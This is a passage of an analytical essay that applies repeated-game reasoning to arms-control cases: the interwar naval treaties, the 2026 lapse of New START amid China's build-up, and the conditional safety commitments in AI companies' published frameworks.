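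Downs and colleagues consider four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. The "missile gap" combined the first two. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting. By September 1961, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Kennedy administration had already sped up its own missile programmes.

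A state can also see a move accurately but misjudge its purpose. In the 1960s, some American analysts mistook a Soviet air-defence system near Tallinn for a defence against ballistic missiles. A problem of control arises when a government orders restraint but its armed forces or weapons builders do something else.

Mistakes like these differ from those in the theory of repeated games, which are random and last one round. The belief in a missile gap lasted for years and always overstated Soviet strength. A rule that overlooks one violation in six would have helped very little, because the United States would have "seen" a violation in every round.

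### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties between the world wars are a good test case because they set limits in tons and gun sizes, and battleships are hard to hide. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The ratio was 5:5:3 for the three largest navies, in that order, and about 1.7 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new ones for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this pause for the three largest navies to the end of 1936.

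The Washington treaty had no definite horizon at first. It was to run until at least the end of 1936, and would then continue until two years after any member gave notice. Japan, which wanted equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice in December 1934, and from then on everyone knew the treaty would expire at the end of 1936.

None of the three largest navies began a battleship in 1935 or 1936, although backward induction predicts that restraint should have ended at once. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty lapsed, and Japan started the *Yamato*, nearly twice the old weight limit, that November. Both had prepared their designs while the treaty was still in force. The limits may have held to the end because battleships took years to build. A navy that broke the rules in 1935 would have gained little, since its rivals would have had plenty of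 time to respond before the ship was ready.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have, so the powers soon began building cruisers right up to those limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them. The 1930 London Naval Treaty capped these heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan and Italy also built cruisers that exceeded 10,000 tons while declaring that they complied, and small, hidden breaches like these are difficult to deter.

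The number of players mattered as well. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, although the peace terms of 1919 restricted its navy. In 1929, it laid down the *Deutschland*, a small but heavily armed warship. France began the battlecruiser *Dunkerque* in 1932, Italy started two larger battleships in 1934, and France began a bigger ship of its own in 1935. These look like a chain of responses in which each ship also alarmed a country it was not built to counter, though the dates alone can't prove this.

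The London treaty allowed the United States, Britain or Japan to exceed its limits if warship building by an outside power threatened that country's security. The country had to notify the other two, which could then increase their own fleets in proportion. A member could therefore respond to an outsider without breaching the treaty, but an outsider's building could also lead all three members to expand their fleets.

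Some of the restraint came from thrift rather than from the naval treaties. The United States left part of its treaty allowance unused for years, and Congress authorised building up to the limits only in 1934. An observer who looked only at American shipyards in the 1920s could easily have concluded that the United States was holding back in return for its rivals' restraint.

### After New START

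New START, between the United States and Russia, was the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces. It covered only some of their weapons. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty was due to expire in 2021, but the two governments extended it to 5 February 2026.

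The limits outlasted the inspections and data exchanges used to verify them. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. It also stopped exchanging data, although both sides said they were still complying, according to *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026).

In 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, in effect an offer to play tit-for-tat. President Trump did not take it up. Hours after the treaty expired, he called for a new one, and his press secretary said she knew of no agreement to observe the old terms in the meantime (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, AFP, 2026). Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal arrangement of at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman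 replied that any extension could only be formal (*Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Reports differ on whether the US Navy began putting more missiles on its submarines after the expiry. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), published five days after the expiry, said the Navy had begun doing so on some submarines. *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, in the Italian newspaper il Giornale, described this as something the Navy could do. It would mean reopening four launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, for a total of 56 missiles. The US Air Force said it was ready to add warheads to its land-based missiles and return all its B-52 bombers to nuclear duty if ordered. Il Giornale also reported that Russia had decided to stay within the old limits on deployed warheads. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this without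 inspections or data exchanges.

The latest public estimates of the arsenals don't settle the matter either, because they date from just before the treaty expired. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, in *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026), gives SIPRI's figures for January 2026. Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads, after four years of increases, and the United States had about 1,770, the same as a year earlier. (Both exceed the treaty limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.) SIPRI expects both numbers to rise.

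The two governments also disagree about whose actions they are responding to. In a July interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's lapse on Washington's readiness to use its spare nuclear capacity. American officials point to China and to Russia's tactical weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Each side can describe its own conduct as a response, so a player's account of its strategy is weak evidence of its actual strategy.

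### A third player outside the bargain

China never joined New START, but its nuclear build-up made the treaty less valuable to the United States. Fox News reported that Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China declined to join disarmament talks at this stage, saying its forces were on a different scale from those of the United States and Russia.

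SIPRI puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads in January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. The two figures are not independent, since Kristensen and Korda also work with SIPRI. China's arsenal grew by about 100 warheads a year from 2023, according to an earlier SIPRI estimate cited by AFP, but by only about 20 in the year to January 2026. Even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

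SIPRI reports that advocates in the United States cite China's new deployments as a reason to deploy more warheads. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes such a case in *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026), which calls for about 2,400 deployed warheads and acknowledges the objection that expansion could set off an uncontrolled arms race.

A third player makes a two-party limit hard to agree on. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined. Russia has argued that Britain and France should count too, so suppose it wants as many as the United States, Britain and France combined. Neither government has stated its demand in these terms, but if both held to it, no pair of arsenal sizes could satisfy them. With about 620 Chinese, 225 British and 290 French warheads, the American and Russian shortfalls would always add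 up to 1,135, however many weapons the two countries built. The naval powers of 1922 avoided this problem because some of them accepted smaller fleets, and their agreement ended when Japan no longer would.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, published by China's state news agency Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits or dates. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

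The same three countries, with Britain and France, had already endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia sent troops into Ukraine the following month and suspended New START a year later. The laboratory groups that reached restraint through discussion could check compliance after every round, whereas the nuclear powers can no longer see nearly as much of what the others are doing.

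### Conditional promises by AI companies

AI companies have published some of the ways they would respond to rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

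The clause is milder than tit-for-tat. It permits a response but doesn't require one, and the response must be smaller than the rival's move. If every developer followed the clause, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, and no two could push each other to lower them step by step. A single developer outside the arrangement could still lower the standard for all, much as a navy outside the treaty of 1930 could.

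Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. By October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

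Such a rule depends on a company's position in the race, not on its rival's last move. It resembles the equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader may pause and a follower races to catch up. If two companies are level, or each believes it is behind, neither has a reason to stop under this rule.

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

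This looks like a unilateral concession that a rival reciprocated, but admitting evaluators does not slow either company down. It probably helps by letting a rival discover a breach sooner, a benefit that Fudenberg and Koh suggest. The two pledges may also have a common cause, since both companies faced the same public and regulators that month.

Nobody can identify a strategy from so few moves. A company that cuts its safeguards after a rival does may be playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, or it may have planned the cut anyway. Even if a company retaliates after each of three violations, a test at the usual 5% level can't rule out that it retaliates only 37% of the time. An observer would need to see about 17 violations, all followed by retaliation, to distinguish a company that always retaliates from one that overlooks one violation in six. The company would also have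 to keep the same policy throughout, and Anthropic rewrote its own within three years of first publishing it.
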